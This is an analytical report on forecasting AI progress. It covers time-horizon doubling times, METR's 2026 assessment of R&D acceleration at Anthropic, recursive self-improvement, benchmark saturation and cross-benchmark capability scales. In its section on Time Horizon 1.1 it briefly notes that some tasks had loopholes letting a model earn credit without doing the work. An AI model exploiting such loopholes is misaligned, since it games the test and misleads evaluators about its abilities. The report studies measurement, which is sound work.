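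| Shape | Months until a one-month horizon (167 hours) | Months until a one-year horizon (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 13 | 22 |
| Exponential | 15 | 30 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 4,000 hours | 15 | 34 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 334 hours | 19 | never |

For the month-long target, the four curve shapes give dates within half a year of each other, a smaller difference than a modest error in the doubling time would cause. For the year-long target, one shape gives a date before the end of 2027 and another gives no date.

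The usual argument for expecting AI progress to accelerate is that AI systems can help build their successors. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, trace the idea to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. Developers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

Feedback of this kind may not steepen the curve, because further progress may become harder. Suppose each doubling of capability speeds up research by 20% but requires 30% more research than the one before. The doubling time then grows by about 8% each time. If each doubling speeds up research by 40% instead, the doubling time shrinks by about 7%. Whether the doubling time grows or shrinks depends on which effect is larger, and neither is easy to measure.

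Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he stresses the need for better data and allows that he could be wrong. Computing power might also be a limit, because AI research needs experiments as well as thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If the two are complements, like cooks and ovens, a lack of computing power would soon hold back even an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

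### The evidence for a speed-up in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* makes the strongest published claim that the feedback has already changed the trend. METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and reported on November 5. They tracked the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

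Forecast dates vary a great deal across that range. If doublings of the time horizon sped up by the same factor as the index's growth, a seven-month doubling time would shrink to 3.7 months at a factor of 1.9, to 5.4 months at 1.3 and to 2.3 months at 3. A target 7.4 doublings away would then take about 27 months to reach, with a range from 17 to 40.

Progress can speed up once or keep accelerating. If it moves to a constant 1.9 times the old rate, the line on a logarithmic plot bends once and then continues straight. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks the speed-up itself may be increasing. One year of faster growth is too little to tell these possibilities apart, and they lead to very different forecasts for a target several years away.

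METR's confidence that AI is causing the current acceleration rests largely on evidence that outsiders can't see. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard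 to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

The slope of the index depends on a few models. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR included unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection to the full data, arguing that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump. Rodriguez reports that the speed-up fell to about 1.4 once Ord allowed for this. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had also raised the possibility that the Mythos jump was temporary and that growth would slow again as computing power returned to its trend.

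Ord's reading still leaves some acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. His reply fairly describes METR's reasoning, but it can't persuade anyone who has not seen the redacted part.

Anthropic's speed-up may not reflect faster progress across the field. It looks smaller when measured against rival companies' models, and METR accepts that Anthropic may partly have been catching up, which would not bring forward the date at which the first system anywhere reaches a target. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar metric, using data that Mother Jones describes as richer than those in METR's report. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like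 an acceleration.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* cites skeptics who observe that spending on computing power seems to drive Anthropic's gains, and that this spending is growing even faster than the capabilities. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But companies also need compute for experiments and for running the AI systems that assist researchers. Even inputs that grow at a steady rate matter for the forecast. If capabilities double only as long as spending keeps multiplying, their growth will slow when investors stop funding the increases, however well the AI systems do research.

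OpenAI's pretraining data provide a second measure of progress in 2026, one that doesn't depend on a set of test questions. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Its chart of these losses shows a steep acceleration in 2026.

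The acceleration stands out partly because progress was so slow in the years before it. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He also relays Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artifact of measurement. One possible cause is a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into units, which affects the loss per unit. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't easily explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

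The flat stretch supports half of what Ge and colleagues proposed. OpenAI's base models did stall, while time horizons kept growing thanks to reasoning and other later stages of training. But from GPT-5.3 onward the base models improved again, and faster than before, so a logistic curve fitted to them at the end of 2025 would have wrongly predicted a lasting plateau.

OpenAI attributes the recent fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. The two companies' accelerations may therefore have different causes, so a forecaster can't simply add them together as evidence for self-improvement. The loss also has an unknown floor, since no model could predict text perfectly. As the loss approaches that floor, the curve will flatten even if the models keep getting better. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains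 in intelligence.

### Choosing between the shapes

Many curve shapes fit the past data, so justifying one of them requires knowing what drives the growth and what could stop it. With processor clock speeds, for example, the heat that faster chips produced was a physical reason to expect the trend to end. To make a comparable argument about AI, a forecaster would need to name an input, such as computing power, data or money, state how much of it the next few doublings require, and show that the supply will or won't keep up.

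METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and found no evidence of any that would block progress in the following 12 months. But its understanding of them changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the result. Even if the result is correct, it supports extrapolating for about a year and is little evidence about a target five years away.

The other way to choose between curves is to test how well each predicts results that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability, comparing curves that included a linear trend and a hyperbolic one. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. This test is fairer than comparing errors on the data used for fitting, because an extra parameter that only fits noise makes the predictions worse.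 However, it can't detect a change that begins after the last measurement.

How long such a test takes depends on how far apart the predictions are. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows by 1.7 doublings a year. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, the horizon would be about 1.5 doublings above the old trend within a year. That is roughly twice the scatter on METR's chart, so a handful of models would be enough to detect it. Ord's factor of 1.4 would put the horizon only 0.7 doublings above the trend, about the same as the scatter. Telling 1.4 from 1.9 is harder still if the models are related and come from one company. By the time there is enough data to distinguish them, a forecaster who needed the answer for a target two or three years off will have lost a good part of the time to prepare.

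## What happens to a curve when its benchmark saturates

More data can settle a dispute about growth rates only if the benchmark can still measure the newest systems. Those systems reach the top of a test's scale first, so saturation makes the most recent points on a capability curve unreliable, and those are the points a forecaster needs most.

### Percentage scores

Suppose all the questions on a test are equally hard and AI systems improve at a constant rate. A natural scale for their ability is the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance of getting a question right. Log-odds are zero when p is 50% and can rise or fall without limit. If they rise by 1 every year and reach zero in year four, the scores follow an S-curve even though ability grows in a straight line.

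| Year | Log-odds | Score | Straight line through years three and five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | −19% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 4% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 119% |

The line fits the middle three years perfectly, so a forecaster with only those scores would have no reason to doubt it. But it reaches 95% a year too early and soon passes 100%. It also gives the first system a score below zero when extended backwards. A line through the scores for years one and three rises by only 11 points a year, so it reaches 50% in year five, a year late. Straight-line forecasts therefore tend to be too slow when a test is new and too fast once systems have passed the halfway mark.

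Real tests mix easy and hard questions. This makes the climb longer and gentler, but the ends are still flat.

A forecaster can straighten the curve by converting each score to log-odds and extrapolating those. Near the top, the conversion depends heavily on where the ceiling is. If guessing earns a share g of the marks and faulty questions hold the best possible score down to c, then

score = g + (c − g) × p

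The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the ceiling c, as the MMLU scores of GPT-4 (86.4%, March 2023), GPT-4o (88.7%, May 2024) and GPT-4.1 (90.2%, April 2025) show. The table lists the values of p from the equation, with g at 25%, and the growth in log-odds per year under four assumed ceilings, including Lee's estimate of about 93%.

| Assumed ceiling | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 |
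|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 94% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 93% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 92% | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Progress slowed from about 2.0 percentage points a year to 1.6. If the ceiling is 100%, ability grew at a nearly constant rate, but if it is 92%, ability growth sped up by about two fifths. The ceiling depends on human judgments about which questions are faulty, so it can easily be off by a percentage point. That error alone is enough to change the latest growth rate by a fifth or more, even without noise in the scores.

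### How quickly tests fill up

In an early survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Simon Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Many came close to saturation soon after release, and gains often came in bursts, which are hard to extrapolate.

Ott and colleagues described patterns without setting a numerical threshold for saturation, but Akhtar and colleagues introduced an index in 2026 that has one. The index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

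The result depends heavily on how the noise is estimated. The standard error for a test of n questions is calculated as if the test had only √n questions, so that a few huge tests don't dominate the comparison. On a test of 10,000 questions where the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, this means calculating the standard error as if there were 100 questions. The standard error of the gap is then 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, which is high. Using all 10,000 questions reduces the standard error to 0.44 points and the index to practically zero.

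Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by counting all the questions. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. Their count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 is therefore much less firm than the ranking. The finding that larger tests are less saturated also follows partly from the formula, because more questions always mean a smaller standard error.

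The results on benchmark age are more useful to a forecaster. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 43% figure is striking because two years is a short time to establish a trend. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help prevent saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either.

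Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, among the expert-written tests that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. Scores on its later versions have since risen quickly toward the maximum. In the second version, a system must work out the rule behind a few examples of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, a result Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

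Scores on the third version, a set of small interactive environments, rose even faster. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI systems scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup. A forecaster who waited for a full year of scores before fitting a curve would have been too late to predict saturation on the adapted setup. Astra's two scores also show that whether a test looks saturated can depend on the setup.

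### Time horizons near the end of the suite

To locate a model's 50% horizon, testers need both tasks it usually solves and tasks it usually fails. As models improve, testers run out of tasks that the models usually fail.

Suppose the ten hardest tasks in an invented suite each take a person 16 hours, and a model's chance of solving one is h ÷ (h + 16), where h is its horizon in hours. This is the logistic curve from METR's method with β set to 1. The table gives estimates of h from these ten tasks alone, each with an exact 95% confidence interval.

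| Tasks solved | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 4 to 70 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours | 20 to 6,300 hours |
| 10 of 10 | no finite estimate | 36 hours and up |

A model with a four-hour horizon would have about a four-in-a-million chance of solving nine or more of the tasks, so the lower end of the interval is well supported. But a model with a 1,000-hour horizon would still fail at least one of the ten about 15% of the time, so nine successes don't rule out a horizon of that length. Each additional success also raises the estimate by much more near a perfect score. A sixth success raises it from 16 hours to 24, while a ninth raises it from 64 hours to 144.

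METR tried to avoid this problem by enlarging its task suite in January, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later METR published its measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, which could reliably do all but a dozen or so of the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

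METR first estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March it revised the estimate to 11 hours and 59 minutes, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) traces the error in the first figure to a penalty in the fitting procedure on β, the steepness of the success curve, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the data for a strong model come from tasks that it usually solves. A flatter curve through those points falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. For weak models, the penalty made the estimated horizon too short.

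The corrected curve for Opus 4.6 is still quite flat. Its 80% horizon is 1 hour and 10 minutes, and tasks have to be ten times longer before success falls to 50%. For a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite, the curve implies a success rate of about 37%. The equivalent figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was about an hour, is about 7%. The suite therefore covered almost all of Sonnet's curve but only the upper part of Opus 4.6's.

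Even the long tasks in the suite have uncertain lengths. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, because an overestimated task is more likely to rank among the longest. This makes the 50% horizons of the best models look too long. METR's attempt to correct for the noise suggests a reduction of about 30%, but is consistent with anything from zero to 60%.

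With so few informative tasks, small changes to the analysis have large effects. METR staff member Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to eight hours or 20. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowers the corrected estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

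Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing the failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. A forecaster who sees a change of this size between two models can't be sure that it reflects performance on long tasks.

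In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's and has a lower upper end, even though Mythos is the stronger model, probably because its fitted curve is steeper. METR calculates the intervals by resampling its existing tasks, which can't make up for the absence of longer ones. On the same day, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

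Statisticians call a reading such as "at least 16 hours" censored. Plotting it as exactly 16 understates growth, and leaving it out drops the most advanced model. Fitting methods for censored data avoid both mistakes by using only the fact that the value is at least 16, but they can't recover how far above 16 it is. In June, METR measured GPT-5.6 at 11 hours and 18 minutes, so the year's leading readings up to then were about 12, at least 16 and 11 hours. Plotted as plain points, they look like a plateau, which could reflect the limits of the suite, a real pause, or differences between two companies' models.

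### The effect on a forecast date

The 2025 forecast's one-month target, a horizon of 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to METR's estimate for models released since 2023, reaching the target takes 15 months. The table shows the same calculation for other starting levels, counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Starting horizon | Where it comes from | Months to 167 hours | Date |
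|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Lower end of the interval | 20 | October 2027 |
| 7 hours 11 minutes | Private tasks only | 18 | August 2027 |
| 12 hours | Corrected estimate | 15 | May 2027 |
| 14.5 hours | First estimate | 14 | April 2027 |
| 66 hours | Upper end of the interval | 5 | July 2026 |

Correcting the fitting error moves the date by only a month, whereas the two ends of the interval give dates 15 months apart. A forecaster who knew that the horizon was exactly 12 hours, but knew only that the doubling time was between two and six months, would also have a 15-month range. When the target is many doublings away, the starting level is usually a smaller source of error than the doubling time. Here the target is close, and saturation has made the starting level uncertain by a factor of 13.

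METR could not have tested whether a model reached a one-month horizon by July 2026, the early date in the table, because its longest task then took 30 hours. The upper end of the interval was therefore an extrapolation that METR could not check until it added longer tasks in November.

Starting from an earlier model that the suite could still measure reasonably well reduces the problem. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes on the enlarged suite. Five doublings at four months each put the one-month target in July 2027, only two months later than the forecast from Opus 4.6. Using the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 moves the date five months earlier, compared with ten for Opus 4.6. However, a forecast from Opus 4.5 ignores any real jump since November. The reading for Opus 4.6 was still influential. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*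 (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that her January forecasts, including a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, were much too conservative.

### Headroom at 80% success

Some observers took the Mythos result to mean that AI had advanced beyond what METR's chart could measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite was saturated only at the arbitrary level of 50% success, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% and even more at 95%. METR's figures for five models, in order of release, can be used to check this.

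| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

Marcus is right that the suite still has room to measure growth in the 80% horizon. Mythos's 80% horizon would have to double more than three times to reach the suite's 30-hour upper end, which would take about 13 months at four months per doubling. The usable room is smaller, because the measurement becomes unreliable well before the horizon reaches the longest task, as happened with the 50% horizon.

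The 80% figures also give reason to doubt the jump that made Opus 4.6 famous. Its 50% horizon was 1.8 times that of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon was only 1.3 times as long. Gemini 3.1 Pro had half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon. A forecaster who plotted the 80% series would have seen nothing unusual in February 2026. This suggests that part of the apparent jump came from the end of the suite with few tasks.

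Mythos, by contrast, had an 80% horizon 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6. This is a larger gain than the 50% readings can show, and it came in a range where the suite still had many tasks. Over the roughly 14 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos, the 80% horizon rose from 10 minutes to 186, doubling every three months or slightly more. Two models can't establish a trend, and Mythos may have been an unusually large jump. Still, the 80% horizons are shorter than the 50% horizons but don't show slower growth. Marcus himself says the 80% chart has the same general shape.

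The 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 94% of its attempts at tasks of roughly 16 minutes to an hour, but its fitted success rate on a half-hour task is only 87%. METR found that other reasonable curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, while lowering their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon were actually over two hours, and the figure for Mythos needed no similar correction, Mythos's horizon would be at most about 1.5 times as long as Opus 4.6's, instead of 2.7 times.

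The curve's shape matters even more at a 95% success rate. METR's formula for the horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). It gives Opus 4.6 a 95% horizon of about five minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a 94% success rate on much longer tasks. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Faulty tasks would also limit the headroom that Marcus sees at 95%. If one task in twenty had a check that rejected every correct solution, a flawless model would score 95%, however long the other tasks were.

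## Joining old and new benchmarks on one scale

When a benchmark saturates, extending its capability curve requires results from another test. Computer engineers have dealt with this problem since the early 1990s. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, released its first processor benchmark in 1989 and replaced it in 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2017.

### Replacing a processor benchmark

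SPEC CPU, as the series became known, has no maximum score. It consists of real programs, such as a compiler. A machine's score on each program is a reference machine's running time divided by the tested machine's, and its overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios.

The suites still became less useful over time. Programs that once took minutes finished so quickly on newer machines that small timing errors mattered. Data that once filled much of a computer's main memory later fit in the processor's cache, a small, very fast memory, so the programs no longer tested the rest of the machine. Manufacturers also tuned their compilers to the test. One program in the 1989 suite, matrix300, spent nearly all its time in a few lines of code that multiplied matrices. Compilers that rearranged those lines made it run several times as fast but did little for most other software, and SPEC dropped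 it in 1992.

SPEC provides no formula for converting scores between suites, so a long-run curve depends on machines that engineers have tested on both the old and new suites. A hypothetical example with two machines shows how this can go wrong.

| Machine | Old suite | New suite | Old score ÷ new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 8 |

A later machine scores 40 on the new suite and is never run on the old one. Converting its score to the old scale gives 400 using machine A's results and 320 using machine B's. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because B is relatively better at the new programs, perhaps because it has a larger cache. We can't tell from the scores whether the later machine is more like A or B.

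The 25% gap is about a third of a doubling, so if performance doubles every two years, the gap moves the date when the curve reaches a target by almost eight months. Every point after the join has the same error, and each later replacement of the suite adds another.

Tuning can push these errors in one direction. Manufacturers tune for the current suite, so a machine built before the new suite appeared tends to do relatively badly on it. This makes its conversion factor too high, as A's may be, and all later machines look faster than they are.

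### One scale for many AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks saturate faster than processor suites, and few AI models have been tested on most of them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore fitted all the available scores at once instead of converting from one test to the next. Their method resembles item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques that estimate test takers' ability and question difficulty together. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

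The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α is large when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because scores then climb from near zero to near 100% over a short range of capability.

Suppose four invented systems have taken an old test, a new one, or both.

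| System | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | 95% | 50% |
| S | not tested | 73% |

The formula makes the log-odds of a score equal to α(C − D). If the old test has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a system's capability equals the log-odds of its old score, which is 0 for P, 2.0 for Q and 2.9 for R. R scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is also 2.9. Q scores 27% on the new test and S scores 73%. Those scores are equally far from 50% in log-odds, so S is as far above R as R is above Q. That puts S at about 3.9, even though S and P have no test in common.

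The link needs two shared systems because the new test has two unknowns, its slope and its difficulty. Both shared systems score near the top of the old test, which is common in practice because a useful new test is too hard for much weaker systems. This makes the link sensitive to small changes in their old scores. If R had scored 93% on the old test instead of 95%, its estimated capability would be 2.6 and S's would be 3.2, which would shorten the distance from P to S by almost a fifth.

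With more data, the fit depends less on any single score. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and the results changed little when they varied that cutoff. The fit doesn't use release dates, but the estimated capability of the leading models still rose roughly in a straight line over time.

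### Checks on the joint scale

The resulting rankings agree with most users' experience, with GPT-5 ranking above o3, for example. The formula also reproduces the scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

Ho and colleagues then compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, which is weak evidence on its own because any two quantities that rise steadily over the years will be correlated. But scores on individual benchmarks also rise over time, and their median R² was lower, at 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Some of these benchmarks had a higher R² than the joint scale, though on at most 13 models each.

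The fit is least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Most models still score close to zero on them, and the curve is so flat there that a large difference in capability barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. A forecaster who used these estimates would then tend to predict that models will master a new test later than they actually will.

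The formula also lets scores range from 0% to 100%, with no allowance for guessing or faulty questions. As models approach a ceiling below 100%, their scores stop rising, and the formula treats this as a lack of progress. Scores on harder benchmarks can correct the error, but only for models tested on them.

### A projection to October 2028

The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. Ho and colleagues extended the trend for three years and projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. They translated this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

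That translation magnifies small differences. The formula is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

so an extra 0.1 units of capability lengthens the horizon by about 45%. A capability of exactly 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The paper also describes 0.55 units a year as a doubling time of around five months, while the formula gives about four. Over three years, the difference between five and four months amounts to a factor of three in the horizon.

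The projection was roughly accurate in its first months. The formula puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three hours, and at 0.55 units of growth a year, the horizon would reach roughly eight hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, though it was imprecise. Six months of rough agreement is weak evidence about 2028, and Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

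### A unit without a natural size

The capability scale has no natural zero or unit. The fit is equally good if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if all of them double while every slope halves. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The ratio of GPT-5's 2.65 to GPT-4's 1.60 depends on where the scale's zero is set, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable. If the zero point were a benchmark whose difficulty is now 1.5, the two models would score 1.15 and 0.10, and the ratio would be 11.5. A "doubling time" for the index would also depend on the zero point. The growth rate of 0.55 units a year depends on the choice of unit, which is set by fixing WinoGrande's slope. If a benchmark that is now twice as steep had its slope fixed at the same value instead, the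 rate would be 1.1 units a year.

Comparisons between growth rates are more robust. METR's factor of 1.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic would be the same with any zero point or unit. But it still depends on the assumption that equal steps on the index represent equal progress at the bottom and at the top. The logistic formula determines which steps count as equal. A different formula could stretch or shrink the upper part of the scale relative to the lower part, which would change the measured acceleration.

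The scale also treats capability as a single quantity. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies optimize for different things. The changing mix of benchmarks is a larger problem for forecasts. If early tests mostly cover common sense and later ones mostly cover mathematics and programming, the index gradually comes to measure different skills, and a fast rise in programming can look like a fast rise in everything. Models scored on both sets of tests can't reveal this shift if companies improved both kinds of skill together for as long as the tests overlapped.

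### Time Horizon 1.1

METR continues its curve by adding longer tasks to the same suite. The unit, human working time, stays the same, so METR needs no conversion factor, but changing the tasks can affect the growth rate.

For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of those it kept. The removed and revised tasks mostly had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model earn credit without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more doubled, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. The net increase in long tasks therefore comes entirely from tasks whose lengths METR estimated.

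METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite. It left out some because they were no longer available or had never been near the frontier. Re-testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so METR kept their old results in the long-run fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
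|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, with old results for the three earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time barely changed, partly because the three earliest points strongly influence the slope and stayed the same. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by about a fifth. The old and new estimates use slightly different sets of models, but the doubling time also falls when the same two models are compared on both suites. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on the old suite and 3.6 on the new one, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 320. The doubling time between them fell from 4.8 months to 3.8.

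METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which is natural when tasks are added without strict selection criteria. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* instead presents the update as confirmation that progress had sped up. The old suite had already shown that speedup, with a doubling time since 2024 well below seven months, and the new suite shows it too. The further drop from 109 days on the old suite to 89 on the new one is a difference between the suites, so it isn't additional evidence of acceleration.

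The new doubling time since 2023 lies just inside the old suite's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR explains, the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks were the same, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be with all new tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyzes both data releases, counts 155 shared tasks and 1,707 shared runs and concludes that the two are not independent replications. A suite with no old tasks might have moved the growth rate further.

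The new suite is still the better instrument because a few unusual families of related tasks have less influence on its results. In that reanalysis, which uses only tasks that a model attempted at least twice, the median model's results covered 78 families on the new suite, compared with 41 on the old one.

METR also changed the software in which the models work, and it measured the effect by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. In the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different success rates, both higher in the old software. On the new tasks, each of the three models METR tested in both systems had nearly the same horizon in each. The new software therefore explains little of the faster growth, a conclusion METR could reach only because it had changed one thing at a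 time.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements again in November with a new task set, TH2. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that some of the tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months.

This doubling time is 16% shorter than the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023. The difference does not measure acceleration, because changing the tasks in January had shortened the doubling time by more than that for largely the same models. The new doubling time is also longer than the 89 days for models since 2024, so even the direction of the change depends on which earlier figure a forecaster chooses.

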